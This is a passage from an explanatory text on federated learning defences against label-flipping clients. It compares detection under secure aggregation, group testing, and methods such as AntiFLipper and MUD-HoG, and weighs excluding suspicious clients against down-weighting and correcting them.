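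Operators have good reason to hide individual clients' updates from the server, because the output-layer changes that reveal flipped labels also reveal correct ones. Perifanis and Pavlidis showed that a server could recover every label a client had trained on from a single update, when the client had taken one training step on five sketches. The attack worked only within a narrow range of settings. When the server saw only the average over five or ten clients, its estimate of how many examples each class had was 75% accurate, worse than the 80% it would have got by assuming that all classes had the same number.

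Adding random noise to the weights for privacy interferes less with tracing. In three tests with such noise, TraceFL found the right client every time, since the server still had access to each noisy model separately.

Part of *AntiFLipper* could work under secure aggregation. The server needs only the total counts for each class, and each client could then calculate its own residual and send back a single number. The paper proposes this variant but does not implement it. The check on the direction of updates, which caught the attackers who falsified their reports, would still need each client's output-layer change.

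*FedGT* (2023) identifies malicious clients under secure aggregation, in experiments with 30 clients, six of them malicious. One general way to do this is group testing. For example, the server can arrange nine clients in a three-by-three grid and see only the sum of the updates in each row and column, never an individual update. If the models built from the second row and the third column both do badly on test data, the client where they cross is the likely culprit. But two faulty clients in different rows and columns would leave four suspects. The server also needs some way to judge each sum, and smaller groups give each client less privacy.

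Many methods also need the same client to take part repeatedly. *AntiFLipper* excludes a client only after flagging it six times, at most once per round. Hospitals take part in every round, so they can reach six flags, but a phone that trains a given model only once cannot.

### Excluding a client or correcting it

A developer who has found a suspicious client still has to decide how to handle it. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Machine Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging* (2019) blocks any client that keeps sending bad updates, whether it is faulty, noisy or malicious. *ASMR* (2025) excludes updates from both malicious and unreliable clients, and adjusts how many it excludes in each round. It assumes that bad updates don't support each other, even if most clients are bad. This assumption is reasonable for unrelated hardware failures, but not for sensors from one faulty batch or hospitals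 that share a labelling mistake.

Exclusion can cost more than it saves. *AntiFLipper* tested attackers that flipped only some of their labels, again with 8 of 20 clients on moderately uneven CIFAR-10 data. The server excluded all eight in each case:

| Labels flipped at each of the eight clients | Accuracy, plain averaging | Accuracy, AntiFLipper |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 73.6% | 72.1% |
| 50% | 71.9% | 71.3% |
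| 100% | 44.2% | 72.0% |

If the clients have equal amounts of data, flipping a quarter of the labels at eight of them makes 10% of all labels wrong. Excluding those eight clients removes the wrong labels, but also a third of the correct ones. The differences in the first two rows are small, but they suggest that a server should not exclude a client whose labels are at least half right just because it can detect the wrong ones. Honest annotators nearly always meet that threshold.

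Gupta, Luo and colleagues designed a system that treats the two kinds of client differently. Gupta, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need*, call it MUD-HoG. The server keeps two records for each client: the average of its last few gradients, which smooths out the randomness of single rounds, and the sum of all its gradients, which reflects what the client has been pushing the model towards. It then sorts the clients in order:

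1. Clients whose recent average points away from the median are sign-flippers, which reverse their updates.
2. Clients whose recent averages lie far from the main group either add noise to their updates or have poor data. The server looks for a gap between the two, since deliberate noise tends to put a client farther out.
3. Clients with similar long-term sums may be flipping labels towards a shared target.
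4. The server excludes the malicious clients and keeps the unreliable ones at a reduced weight.

Unreliable clients are kept because they may hold data nobody else has. A cheap camera takes poor pictures, but it may be the only one to photograph a rare class. In the image experiments of Li and colleagues, dropping the clients with distorted pictures gave lower accuracy than keeping them at a small weight. Gupta and colleagues report that MUD-HoG lost only about 1% of accuracy with up to 47.5% of the clients malicious, and could also detect unreliable clients when they made up as much as 10%.

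However, "unreliable" in that paper means blurred or low-resolution images, not wrong labels. A clinic that labels all its stroma as fat by mistake sends the same kind of update as an attacker with the same target. If two clinics follow the same mistaken guideline, their long-term sums will be similar, and the server will probably exclude them as attackers. The method also assumes that attackers attack in every round.

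Updates don't show whether wrong labels are deliberate, so it makes more sense to choose the response by what the client's data can still contribute. A client with a few wrong labels can stay, perhaps with one of the label-correction methods described earlier. A client that has swapped two classes throughout still has useful data, and an honest operator could correct the labels quickly if told which classes to check. TraceFL could help identify those classes, since it links a client to a specific confusion, such as stroma with fat.

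A federation of hospitals could check a flagged client's labels before excluding it. The server reduces the client's weight for some rounds, much as the loss-trend method does, and asks the hospital to have a second person review a sample from the suspected class. If the labels are right, the client has rare cases or a different scanner, and the server restores its weight. If they are wrong, the hospital corrects them. The server excludes only clients that refuse to check, or whose updates don't change after they say they have fixed the problem. The operator of an app on millions of anonymous phones can't ask users to check their labels, so capping each client's influence is more practical than searching for the client responsible.
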